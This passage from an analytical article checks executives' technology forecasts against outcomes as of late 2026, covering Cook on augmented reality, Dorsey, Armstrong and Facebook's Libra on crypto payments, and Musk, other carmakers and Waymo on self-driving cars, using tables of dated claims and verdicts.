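When Cook spoke in Utah, AR meant putting computer images over the wearer's surroundings, as the World Economic Forum's article described it. On a strict reading, most of Meta's glasses are not AR, because they show no images. The exception in 2025 was the $799 Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens. It reached US stores only at the end of September, so it can account for little of that year's 7 million sales. Meta and EssilorLuxottica added a range of audio glasses in September 2026, according to EssilorLuxottica (2026).

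Devices that do show images remain a much smaller business. In the second quarter of 2026, mixed-reality headsets made up 49.3% of the headset market that IDC tracks, and "extended reality" glasses another 46%, according to IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*. That leaves less than 5% for pure VR and AR devices together. IDC said AR shipments grew 14.1% "from a small base".

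On a generous reading, Meta's glasses meet Cook's conditions. They don't enclose the wearer or need a cable, and millions of people find them acceptable enough to buy. They also add information to the real world, since a wearer can look at a building and ask the assistant what it is. On this view, images were only one way to deliver that help, and speech delivered it first. Cook's forecast was about a technology, not Apple, so a competitor's product could fulfil it.

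Cook deserves credit for seeing which kind of device people would tolerate, but his forecast was not true even on the generous reading. About a billion people live in developed countries, so even if all 9 million pairs were there and in daily use, less than 1% of the population would be using them, which is not "a significant portion" in any ordinary sense.

Cook's Utah remarks rule out an even more generous reading of his prediction, which would count AR on phones. Snap has said that more than 300 million people a day use AR features in Snapchat, such as filters that add images to a face, and Fortune's article declared in February 2017 that Pokémon Go lived up to Cook's expectation that AR is for everyone. But in Utah, Cook said he could imagine everyone in the room using AR "if the technology was there, which it's not today", and Pokémon Go had already been out for almost three months.

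Supporters of a vague forecast can later pick whatever has succeeded and claim that the speaker meant that. The only way to prevent this is to settle the forecast's meaning from the original words before looking at the products. Cook's forecast requires a product that puts images over the real world and that a large share of people in rich countries use in everyday life. No product so far meets all of these conditions.

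Apple plans to show its first smart glasses in June 2027 and ship them by the end of that year, according to Gurman's reporting in MacRumors' *Apple's Smart Glasses Strategy Hinges on Siri and iPhone Apps* (2026). Apple glasses with a display are still several years away, according to *Apple’s AR Glasses To Replace The Vision Pro Lineup* (Sohail, 2026). If the first model sells well, many people will probably say that Cook was right about AR, even though it won't have a display for AR images.

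## Jack Dorsey, Brian Armstrong and Facebook on crypto payments

Executives who predicted that people would pay with digital currencies usually named a year, so their forecasts are easier to check than Tim Cook's for augmented reality, which never did. Bitcoin, the oldest of these currencies, dates from 2009 and is not issued by a central bank. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of a record of every payment, known as a blockchain, and anyone can send bitcoin to anyone else without a bank. Many other cryptocurrencies work in similar ways. People can spend them as money or hold them as an investment, and forecasts often have to be read carefully to tell which use they were about.

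### Dorsey's single world currency

In March 2018 Jack Dorsey, who then ran both Twitter and the payments company Square, told The Times of London that the world would end up with one currency. "I personally believe that it will be Bitcoin," he said, and he expected this to take "probably over ten years, but it could go faster" (Shen, 2018, *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Says Bitcoin Will Be the World’s Universal Currency*). Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, thought bitcoin was a bubble. It then cost about $9,000.

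The deadline depends on what Dorsey meant by "over". If he meant "in the course of ten years", the deadline is March 2028. The Next Web's *Twitter CEO says Bitcoin will be the world’s primary currency by 2028* (2018) uses this reading. If he meant "more than ten years", he set no deadline and the forecast can't be scored. On the 2028 reading, the forecast is still open, with about 15 months left.

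The prediction will almost certainly fail. Governments would have to give up some 180 national currencies and collect taxes in bitcoin, and so far policy has moved in the opposite direction. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, then withdrew most of that status in early 2025 under a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund. Workers and shops would also have to accept large swings in value. Bitcoin rose above $126,000 in 2025 and stood at about $80,700 in the fall of 2026, so a salary fixed in bitcoin at the peak would have lost more than a third of its dollar value.

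Bitcoin's network is also too small for the job. It handles about seven payments a second, or 600,000 a day, which is roughly one payment every 37 years for each of the world's eight billion people. Dorsey admitted that bitcoin was slow and costly but expected newer technology to fix this, and he had just invested in Lightning Labs, a startup working on a second network that runs on top of bitcoin. Two people who use this network lock up some bitcoin together, pay each other as often as they like, and record only the opening and closing of the arrangement on the blockchain. This saves a lot of space, but the blockchain has room for fewer than 300 million more transactions before March 2028, so most people still could not open even one such arrangement of their own. Companies could get around the limit by holding bitcoin for their customers and settling up among themselves, but then they would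 be acting much like banks.

Dorsey softened the claim within two months. At a conference in May 2018 he was still positive that the internet would get a "native currency", but he only hoped it would be bitcoin, according to Reisinger (2018) in *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Hopes Bitcoin Will Become the Internet’s Own Currency*. He gave no date this time. He told the audience, "Let's not wait for it to happen, let's help it happen", an unusually open statement of why an executive might make such a forecast. Square was already letting customers buy and sell bitcoin in its app.

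### Armstrong's billion people

Brian Armstrong co-founded and still runs Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange. He has been predicting a billion crypto users since 2018. At a technology conference early that September, he said the number of people in crypto would grow from about 40 million to a billion within five years. Later that month he put it as a wish, and *Coinbase Wants To Be Too Big To Fail* (Roberts, 2018) quoted him as saying, "I really want to see crypto be used by a billion people."

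In July 2019 Armstrong said that having a billion people use Coinbase's products every day was "my goal in five years", according to The Daily Hodl (2019), a crypto news site. By August he had extended the time frame to "five to ten years", according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase CEO Armstrong Says Crypto Is Path to Financial Inclusion* (2019). The Daily Hodl's *1,000,000,000 People Will Engage in Blockchain Economy Within a Decade* (2020) reported a forecast he gave to Forbes, and Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Predicts One Billion Crypto Users Within a Decade* (2022) reported one he made at an investment conference.

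| Date | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2018 | The number of people in crypto will grow from 40 million to a billion | Forecast | September 2023 | Missed |
| Late September 2018 | He "really" wants a billion people to use crypto | Wish | September 2023 | None |
| July 2019 | A billion people a day will use Coinbase's products | Goal | July 2024 | None |
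| August 2019 | The same | Goal | August 2029 | None |
| February 2020 | The number of people engaging with blockchain assets will grow from 50 million to a billion | Forecast | February 2030 | Open |
| May 2022 | A billion people will have used or tried crypto, up from 200 million | Forecast | May 2032 | Open |
| May 2022 | A "substantial portion of GDP" will happen in the crypto economy | Forecast, offered as "my guess" | May 2042 | Too vague to score |

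In September 2018 the billion was forecast to be five years away, and in May 2022 it was forecast to be ten years away, so the target date moved back almost nine years in less than four. The claim also got weaker, because someone who bought $20 of bitcoin in 2021 and never looked at it again has "used or tried" crypto but would not normally be called a user.

In Armstrong's defense, people should change a forecast when the evidence changes, and by 2022 the first date was clearly out of reach. The later forecasts were also more sensible. The 2018 version required the number of users to grow by about 90% a year, the 2020 version by 35%, and the 2022 version by 17%. But Armstrong doesn't say in any of these reports that he had been wrong. The 2020 and 2022 forecasts are also reporters' paraphrases, and a reporter can turn a hope into a prediction, as Blockworks did with Zuckerberg's goal for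 the metaverse.

### Owners and users

How far the 2018 forecast missed depends on who counts as being "in crypto". The widest measure is ownership. *Crypto Market Sizing 2025* (2026), from the exchange Crypto.com, estimates that there were 741 million owners in December 2025. The company's estimate for the end of 2023, three months after Armstrong's deadline, was 580 million. *State of Crypto 2025* (2025), from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimates 716 million owners but only 40 million to 70 million active users, who regularly make transactions on a blockchain.

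So there are at least ten owners for every active user. Most owners bought coins through an exchange and left them there. The exchange tracks who owns what in its own books, so these customers may never make a blockchain transaction themselves. Active users are also hard to count, because blockchains record addresses, which work a little like account numbers, and one person can have dozens. a16z crypto found about 181 million active addresses a month and concluded that far fewer people were behind them.

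Both counts of owners are estimates. Crypto.com's researchers combine blockchain data with "blended parameters", so the result depends partly on their assumptions. The companies that publish the numbers also have an interest in large ones, since Crypto.com sells crypto and Andreessen Horowitz was an early investor in Coinbase. The latter has lately moved away from the word "crypto". In October 2026, Tomlin (2026) noted in *A16z's crypto predictions aged like milk* that the firm had renamed its flagship crypto fund a "frontier" fund. The figure of 741 million would mean that about one adult in eight worldwide owns crypto. In the United States, where buying it is easy, a Federal Reserve survey found that 9% of adults had bought or held any in the past year. Ownership may well be more common in countries with high inflation, but the global estimate looks high.

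Ownership is still the fairest measure for Armstrong's forecast, because his starting point of 40 million people only makes sense as a count of owners. Coinbase alone had 25 million customer accounts at the time, according to Roberts. At the deadline, the number of owners was more than 400 million short of his forecast, and three years later it still hasn't reached that number. The number of active users is less than a tenth of what he forecast.

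Armstrong was right that crypto ownership would grow. If the estimates are roughly comparable, the number of owners grew about 18-fold between 2018 and 2025, which is fast for any financial product. Ownership grew by about 12% in 2025, and at that rate it would pass a billion in 2028. The 2020 and 2022 forecasts could then both come true on time, if people who own coins but don't use them are counted. His goal for Coinbase was much further off. In mid-2024, when the five years ran out, about 8 million customers a month were making transactions there, against a target of a billion a day.

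### Libra

Facebook's plan was more ambitious than either man's forecast because the company intended to build the currency itself. On June 18, 2019, it announced Libra, a "simple global currency" for billions of people. Libra was to be a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a steady value, unlike bitcoin. To do this, the issuer keeps a reserve of ordinary money and safe investments and promises to exchange each token for its fixed value. Most stablecoins are worth one US dollar, but Libra's value would have followed a basket of several currencies.

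Facebook was one of 28 founding members of the Libra Association, a Geneva body that would run the currency. The others included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber and Spotify. In its white paper, the association set a plan for a "target launch" in the first half of 2020. Facebook made a forecast about its own digital wallet for Libra, writing in its announcement that "we expect to launch in 2020", which gives a deadline of December 31, 2020.

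Officials objected at once. In July Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), told Congress that Libra raised serious concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. France's finance minister said in September that he would not allow it in Europe. In October two US senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe, warning that if they took part, they could expect close scrutiny of all their payment business, not just Libra. PayPal had already left. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and eBay followed within days. The association had 21 members when it signed its charter in mid-October.

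The association then scaled the project back. In April 2020 it added separate coins tied to single currencies, because governments feared that a basket currency could compete with their own. In December 2020, the month of Facebook's deadline, it renamed the project Diem, partly to distance it from Facebook. It now planned a single dollar coin. In May 2021 it withdrew its application for a Swiss license and moved to the United States, where Silvergate, a small California bank with many crypto customers, was to issue the coin. Journalists later reported that Fed officials had told Silvergate that summer they were uneasy about the plan and could not promise to allow it. In January 2022 the association sold its technology to Silvergate for about $182 million in cash and shares. No Libra or Diem coin reached the public, so Facebook's forecast was wrong.

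### Who killed it?

David Marcus, who led the project at Facebook, wrote in November 2024 that by the spring of 2021 the team had answered every regulatory concern and Powell was ready to allow a limited launch. According to Marcus, Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, then told Powell that allowing it would be political suicide, and the Fed's top lawyer told the banks involved by phone that the Fed could not stop them but was not comfortable with the plan. Marcus called the project's end "100% a political kill". He also admitted that he was not in the room when Yellen spoke to Powell, so the most important part of his account is secondhand.

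Other evidence partly supports this. The senators' 2019 letter was effectively a threat. The Fed never formally refused the project, but when Diem announced the sale, its chief executive said that regulators had praised the design while making clear that the project could not go ahead.

The regulators also had reasons that weren't political. In a November 2021 report on stablecoins, the Treasury, the Fed and other agencies warned that holders might all rush to cash in their tokens at once, as in a bank run, and that a stablecoin could become so widespread that its failure would disrupt ordinary payments. They also worried about a commercial giant controlling a currency. These concerns applied to Libra more than to any other coin because Facebook had more than two billion users. The unease about Silvergate also looks reasonable in hindsight. Its customers withdrew billions of dollars after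 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, the bank announced in March 2023 that it would close, and the Fed later fined it for poor monitoring of customers' transactions.

Even if Marcus is right about everything, his account does not excuse the forecast. Facebook said it expected to launch in 2020, but by Marcus's timeline the project was not ready until the spring of 2021. Yellen's remark could explain why Diem never launched, but it came too late to explain the missed deadline. Regulators had probably been slowing the team down from the start, as Marcus would argue, but a company that plans to issue money for billions of people can expect regulators to take their time. Facebook had particular reason to expect delays, since it was about to pay a $5 billion fine over its handling of users' data.

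A forecaster can deal with this by making the forecast conditional: "If regulators approve, we will launch within six months." If they don't approve, the forecast counts as neither a hit nor a miss. Facebook came close to this in July 2019, when Marcus promised Congress not to offer Libra until it had the necessary approvals, but the company had already published a launch date without that condition. Investors and partners needed to know whether the coin would exist, and regulatory approval was always the biggest doubt.

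### Paying with crypto in 2026

All three predictions implied that ordinary people would pay with crypto. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) provides the best official evidence for the United States. It presents results from a yearly survey that has included questions on crypto since 2021. The table shows the percentage of adults who did each thing in the previous 12 months.

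| Use of cryptocurrency | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought it or held it as an investment | 11 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Bought something or made a payment with it | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sent it to friends or family | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any use | 12 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The share of adults who invest in crypto rises and falls with the market, but the share who pay with it has stayed at 1% or 2% for five years. The true share may be a little lower, because the Fed runs the survey online and probably reaches people who are more comfortable with technology than average. Of those who paid with crypto, 26% said the main reason was that the recipient preferred it. Another 19% wanted the money to arrive faster, and 14% found it cheaper. Among adults without a bank account, 6% used crypto for transactions, compared with 2% of other adults. Libra's founders had talked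 a great deal about helping people without accounts, so they were right about who might want the product, but few adults lack an account and only a small share of those used crypto this way.

### Stablecoins without the trading

Stablecoins have grown much faster than these figures suggest. Over $300 billion of them were in circulation by late 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2020, and Tether and USDC made up 87% of the total. According to a16z crypto, stablecoin transactions came to $46 trillion in a year, nearly three times Visa's volume, though it warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. Its estimate fell to $9 trillion after it filtered out bots and similar activity.

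Most of that volume is still not payments. A trader who swaps bitcoin for a stablecoin and back again adds to the total twice without buying anything, and an exchange adds to it by moving tokens between its own accounts. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments*, an analysis done with the data firm Artemis, counts only transactions that looked like real payments, such as wages, money sent home by migrants, and bills between companies. It puts these at about $390 billion in 2025, out of as much as $35 trillion in total, which is around 1% of the raw volume and 0.02% of all payments in the world.

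Any method of separating payments from trading involves judgment, because a blockchain records that money moved but not why. An earlier count, Artemis' *Stablecoin Payments from the Ground Up* (2025), used data from companies that settle payments for known customers and identified only $72.3 billion in payments. This figure is better read as a minimum, since it leaves out every company that didn't take part. In both studies, payments are a tiny part of the headline figures.

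Of the $390 billion, $226 billion was businesses paying other businesses, and about $90 billion was wages and money transfers. Spending on cards linked to stablecoins, the closest thing to a consumer using crypto in a shop, was $4.5 billion. About 60% of the value came from Asia, nearly all of it from Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan. Latin America and Africa, where the case for a cheap alternative to banks is strongest, each sent less than $1 billion, although a16z crypto reports fast growth in crypto wallet use in Argentina, Colombia and Nigeria.

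McKinsey says stablecoin payments more than doubled in 2025, and those between businesses grew more than eightfold. If the total kept doubling every year and other payments did not grow, stablecoins would reach 1% of the world's payments in the early 2030s. Armstrong is now counting on growth like this. He told investors in September 2026 that stablecoin payments would be an important source of revenue for Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Confident Stablecoin Payments Will Fuel Growth* (2026).

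### How much of it came true in another form

Libra's supporters have the strongest case for having been partly right. People can now use stablecoins to send a dollar almost anywhere in the world in seconds for less than a cent, which is much of what Facebook promised in 2019. But other companies issue the coins, the typical user is a trader or a business, and there is no new global currency. More than 99% of stablecoins are tied to the US dollar.

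That last figure counts against Dorsey. If the internet is getting a native currency, as he confidently predicted, it is the dollar in a new form. Bitcoin has become a successful investment, worth about nine times what it was when he made the forecast, but that doesn't support his prediction that people would use it as money. The rise in price may even have discouraged them, since few people want to spend something they expect to be worth more next year. Goldman Sachs came closer in early 2018, when it argued that digital currencies would last but that bitcoin was unlikely to win.

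US law has also changed since Diem's sale. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which was to take effect by January 2027. It lets banks and other approved companies issue stablecoins if they hold at least a dollar in cash or other safe assets for every dollar of tokens. Issuers may not pay interest to holders. The law also reflects one of the regulators' old worries about Facebook, since a listed company whose main business is not finance can issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Fed and the federal deposit insurer all agree.

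Meta has returned to crypto payments, this time relying on other companies. By August 2026 advertisers could pay it in USDC, and it also offered to pay some creators in crypto, according to *Meta Ads introduces stablecoin payment options* (Hutchinson, 2026). An outside company converts the advertisers' tokens into local currency for Meta, which says that it "does not issue, sell or custody stablecoins". In late November *Το Muse φέρνει επανάσταση* (Bankingnews, 2026), an article on a Greek financial site, described a larger plan by Zuckerberg to turn Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp into a worldwide shopping and payments system linked to Meta's Muse AI and to crypto. That is close to what Facebook wanted from Libra in 2019, except that someone else would issue the currency.

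## Elon Musk and the carmakers on self-driving cars

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has predicted almost every year since 2015 that cars would soon drive themselves. He kept moving the date, as Armstrong did with his forecast of a billion crypto users. But most of Musk's forecasts had clearer thresholds and shorter deadlines, so many more of them can be scored.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within a certain area or in certain conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. A robotaxi is a taxi that works at Level 4. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). It later added "Supervised" to the name.

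### Musk's deadlines

In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" within two years, according to Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US*. In another interview that year he estimated about three years, so the table uses the later date.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Complete autonomy | End of 2018 | Missed |
| January 2016 | Owners will be able to "summon" a Tesla from across the country | January 2018 | Missed |
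| April 2017 | A Tesla will drive itself from California to New York | End of 2017 | About eight years late on a loose reading, otherwise missed |
| April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 will be complete | End of 2020 | Missed |
| July 2025 | "Autonomous ride-hailing in probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed |
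| May 2026 | Driving without supervision will be "widespread" in the US | End of 2026 | Too vague to score |

Musk first described the coast-to-coast drive in October 2016 as a goal. At the TED conference in April 2017, he forecast that by November or December Tesla "should be able to" make the trip with "no controls touched". In 2018 he told shareholders it would happen within three to six months, and in May 2019 he said by the end of that year. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes a reader who says that such a drive appears to have happened nine years after the original promise, with people charging the car. Musk had expected the car to charge itself.

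Musk based his forecast of a million robotaxis on the hundreds of thousands of cars Tesla was building each year, which he said already had the cameras and computer they needed. Once the software was good enough, Tesla could send it to every car at once, and owners could rent out their cars as taxis when they weren't driving them. But the software was not ready in 2020, and the computer was too weak. Tesla has since acknowledged that cars with Hardware 3, the computer it presented on the day of the forecast, cannot drive unsupervised. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped a shareholder question about free upgrades for those cars on its October 2026 call with investors.

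Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its FSD software at the end of September 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, an article on the Chinese site Tencent News, but a person still has to watch the road in every car that uses it. In April 2026 Musk said that customers' cars would drive unsupervised in the last quarter of the year at the earliest. In October Tesla's head of AI said this would happen around the second quarter of 2027.

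The July 2025 forecast about half the US population was wrong by a wide margin. At the end of that year, Tesla offered rides around Austin and San Francisco, where about 3% of Americans live, with an employee in the car.

### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about ten cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat. It began carrying passengers without monitors in early 2026. In May 2026 it had about 30 cars operating without monitors in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and Electrek saw no evidence that Tesla could expand fast enough to fulfill Musk's prediction of "widespread" service.

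Growth has been much faster since then. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). That month it added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. By November the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. It also ran in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still have drivers because of California's rules. In early December Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with volunteer reports, counted more than 1,300 vehicles. Even if several hundred of them have drivers, the driverless fleet has grown more than twentyfold since May.

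Tesla said on December 2 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the total might include supervised driving. Tesla's driverless cars had covered about 2 million miles by the end of September, so they would have needed to average almost 900,000 miles a week for nine weeks to reach 10 million alone. Their best week by mid-October was 558,000 miles. Their mileage was growing by more than 10% a week, so it is possible that they reached 10 million, but Tesla has not published the breakdown.

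The May forecast did not define "widespread," so people can judge it differently depending on whether they look at the service's growth or the area it covers. The metropolitan areas around the eight cities where Tesla offers driverless rides hold about 34 million people, a tenth of the US population, and Tesla serves only part of each area. That is still far short of the half of the population that Musk expected the service to reach by the end of 2025.

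### Counting all the predictions, including the dull ones

A list of Musk's statements on self-driving, like any list of famous failures, is a biased sample. Hudson Labs (2026), a company that sells AI research tools to investors, compiled a wider sample of 151 public predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. Its table covers factories, deliveries, prices and insurance as well as robotaxis, and lists each prediction's deadline and its outcome as of July 16, 2026.

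The table below counts the 47 predictions that Musk made from February 19, 2019 to January 26, 2022. The deadlines for all but two have passed.

| Topic | On time | Not on time | Not scorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving and robotaxis | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Everything else | 7 | 26 | 3 |
| All | 8 | 36 | 3 |

Musk's hit rate for those three years was therefore 8 of 44, or 18%. It was 9% for self-driving and 21% for everything else. These figures don't cover the 104 predictions he made afterwards.

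Musk's one correct forecast about self-driving was that Tesla would release a limited test version of FSD on October 20, 2020, and he made it only eight days before that date. His other correct forecasts were also about Tesla's own business. He said that Tesla would make cars in volume in Shanghai by the end of 2019, return to profit and choose two factory sites, and it did. Tesla started building the Model Y about eight months earlier than he had forecast. It also increased deliveries by 87% in 2021, when he had forecast more than 50%.

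Hudson Labs had to make choices that affect the count:

- A late success counts as a failure.
- A moved deadline counts as a new prediction. Musk gave three dates for an event called Battery Day and missed all of them, so one delay produced three failures. A mistaken tweet about 2019 production, which he corrected within hours, also produced three.
- Hopes and aims count as predictions, such as a hope to launch an insurance product within a month.
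- Loose dates become exact ones. "A couple of months" from late January 2020 became March 31.
- A condition doesn't excuse a failure if something else was also missing. Musk said in April 2020 that robotaxis would be ready that year, subject to regulators' approval. Hudson Labs scored this as a miss because the cars still needed a driver's supervision, whatever regulators thought.

None of these choices changes the hit rate much. Merging the repeated forecasts removes five failures and raises the rate to 21%. Also dropping three statements of aims or hopes raises it to 22%.

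The scoring of Musk's "feature-complete" prediction is more debatable. He said in February 2019 that FSD would reach that stage by the end of the year, and Hudson Labs judged the claim by whether the car could drive unsupervised. But Musk had said in the same interview that the car would still need supervision. Tesla came closer to meeting his own definition, which was a car that can make a whole trip by itself while supervised. It released a version for city streets to its first test drivers in October 2020, about ten months after the deadline.

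The table also allows a rough check of Musk's calibration. He seldom gives percentages, but Hudson Labs' summaries use the word "probably" for eight of the 47 predictions. Seven of those have resolved, and only one happened on time, whereas probable events should happen more than half the time. Three of the failures were Battery Day again, so the record is one success in five separate events. Even if each event had a 50% chance of happening on time, a record that bad would occur almost one time in five, so the sample is too small to prove overconfidence by itself.

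### Near misses and slips

In January 2020 Musk said that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year. It delivered 499,550. Judged strictly as right or wrong, that forecast failed, as did his forecast of a million robotaxis. But Tesla fell only 0.09% short of 500,000 deliveries, in a year when the pandemic shut its main factory for weeks, while it had no robotaxis at all. An investor who relied on the delivery forecast would have done well, but relying on the robotaxi forecast would have meant misjudging the whole business.

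The slips were very different, as these examples from Hudson Labs show.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of the new Model S begin | May 2021 | June 2021 | 10 days |
| The Berlin factory opens | End of 2021 | March 2022 | Under 3 months |
| Tesla sells its own car insurance | May 2019 | August 2019 | 3 months |
| Customers can subscribe to FSD monthly | End of 2020 | July 2021 | 6½ months |
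| Cybertruck production starts | End of 2021 | Deliveries in November 2023 | 23 months |
| Robotaxis in some markets | End of 2021 | June 2025 with monitors, early 2026 without | 3½ to 4 years |
| A driver can sleep on the way | End of 2020 | Not yet | Almost 6 years so far |

Thirteen of the 36 failed predictions came true at a known later date. Twelve of these were about factories, products, events or sales, and they came true a median of about five months late. If predictions that came true up to a year late counted as successes, Musk's hit rate outside self-driving would rise from 21% to 55%, while his rate on self-driving would stay at 9%.

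Readers of Musk's forecasts could therefore add about half a year to his date for a factory or product, with some risk of a much longer delay. No such correction works for his self-driving forecasts. Someone who had added two years to each of his dates in 2016 would still have been wrong every time until now.

### Why self-driving slipped by years

Tesla had built factories before, so its managers knew what steps remained and could speed them up with money and staff. Nobody knew how much work remained on self-driving. Musk conceded in July 2021 that he "didn't expect it to be so hard".

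Steady progress can also mislead observers. If a car needs help once every 1,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a month and could reasonably feel that the system was nearly finished. But a million robotaxis driving 150 miles a day would need help 150,000 times a day. To do without drivers, the software has to handle rare situations that most owners never see. In January 2026 Musk raised his estimate of the driving data Tesla needed from 6 billion miles to 10 billion, and in April he still cited complex intersections, bad road markings and weather as reasons for delay.

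Musk also had reason to be optimistic in public, since Tesla was selling FSD to customers on the promise of what it would become. Those sales have led to lawsuits. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation. He had forecast that number for 2020, and he now has until 2035 to reach it.

### Ford, Lyft and General Motors

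Ford was also optimistic. In August 2016 its chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that the company would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel or pedals for use in ride-hailing services by 2021. Ford described this in its press release as an intention, so it counts as a plan, not a forecast, under the scoring rule. The company invested $1 billion in the startup Argo AI to carry out the plan. In 2019 Fields's successor, Jim Hackett, admitted that Ford had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive.

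Ford cars with Argo's system began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami in December 2021, just within the original deadline, but they had steering wheels and safety drivers. In October 2022 Ford and its partner Volkswagen closed Argo. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and Jim Farley, by then its chief executive, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford shifted its spending to driver-assistance systems.

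In a September 2016 essay, John Zimmer, the president and co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's US rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. Both forecasts were wrong. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021, five months before the first deadline, and human drivers still provide nearly all its rides. About nine in ten US households have a car.

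In 2017 General Motors told investors that it would launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise missed that date but opened a driverless service to the public in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

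Giving up was cheaper for these companies than continuing. A company's forecast about its own product can fail because the technology is late or because the company stops working on it.

### Waymo's slow success

Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. Fields would have been right if he had said only that somebody would run such a service by 2021, though such services were late to reach a large scale.

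By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by late October it operated in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026 and had driven 271.3 million since 2020, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Its fleet has about 4,000 vehicles. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so at its second-quarter pace Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000.

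In each new city, Waymo studies the streets, tests with its own staff, admits a limited number of riders and later lets anyone use the app. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). When Musk forecast a million cars, he assumed that Tesla could skip this process. But Tesla's robotaxis also work inside mapped-out areas, and the company has expanded from city to city much as Waymo has.

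Tesla is catching up with Waymo in some places. In the week that ended on October 18, its best week, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard. Waymo's weekly average there was 406,000 miles from April to June, the latest figure it had published. Musk compared the two figures and wrote that "It was never a real contest". Across the country, Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla.

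Waymo hasn't shown that robotaxis make money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California, where Waymo provided 1.5 million rides in September, its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

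Leaders at Google and its self-driving car company, Waymo, were too optimistic as well. In September 2012 Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Selected members of the public did start riding in Waymo's cars in Phoenix in April 2017, but with an employee at the wheel. If "experience" means a ride with no driver, open to anyone, Brin was three years late. In March 2018 Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet in the first two years of their production. It now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), about five years later than it first planned to reach that number.

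The main difference between Waymo and the companies that dropped out was that Alphabet kept funding Waymo. Waymo missed its forecasts by three to five years, which isn't much better than Musk's record with the first robotaxis. But it offered driverless taxi rides in Phoenix more than five years before Tesla offered them anywhere.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was one of the few critics of these forecasts who made his own. On January 1, 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He labels a prediction "NET 2028" if he thinks something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" if he thinks it will happen by 2031, and "NIML" if he thinks it won't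 happen in his lifetime. Each year he marks the resolved predictions as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

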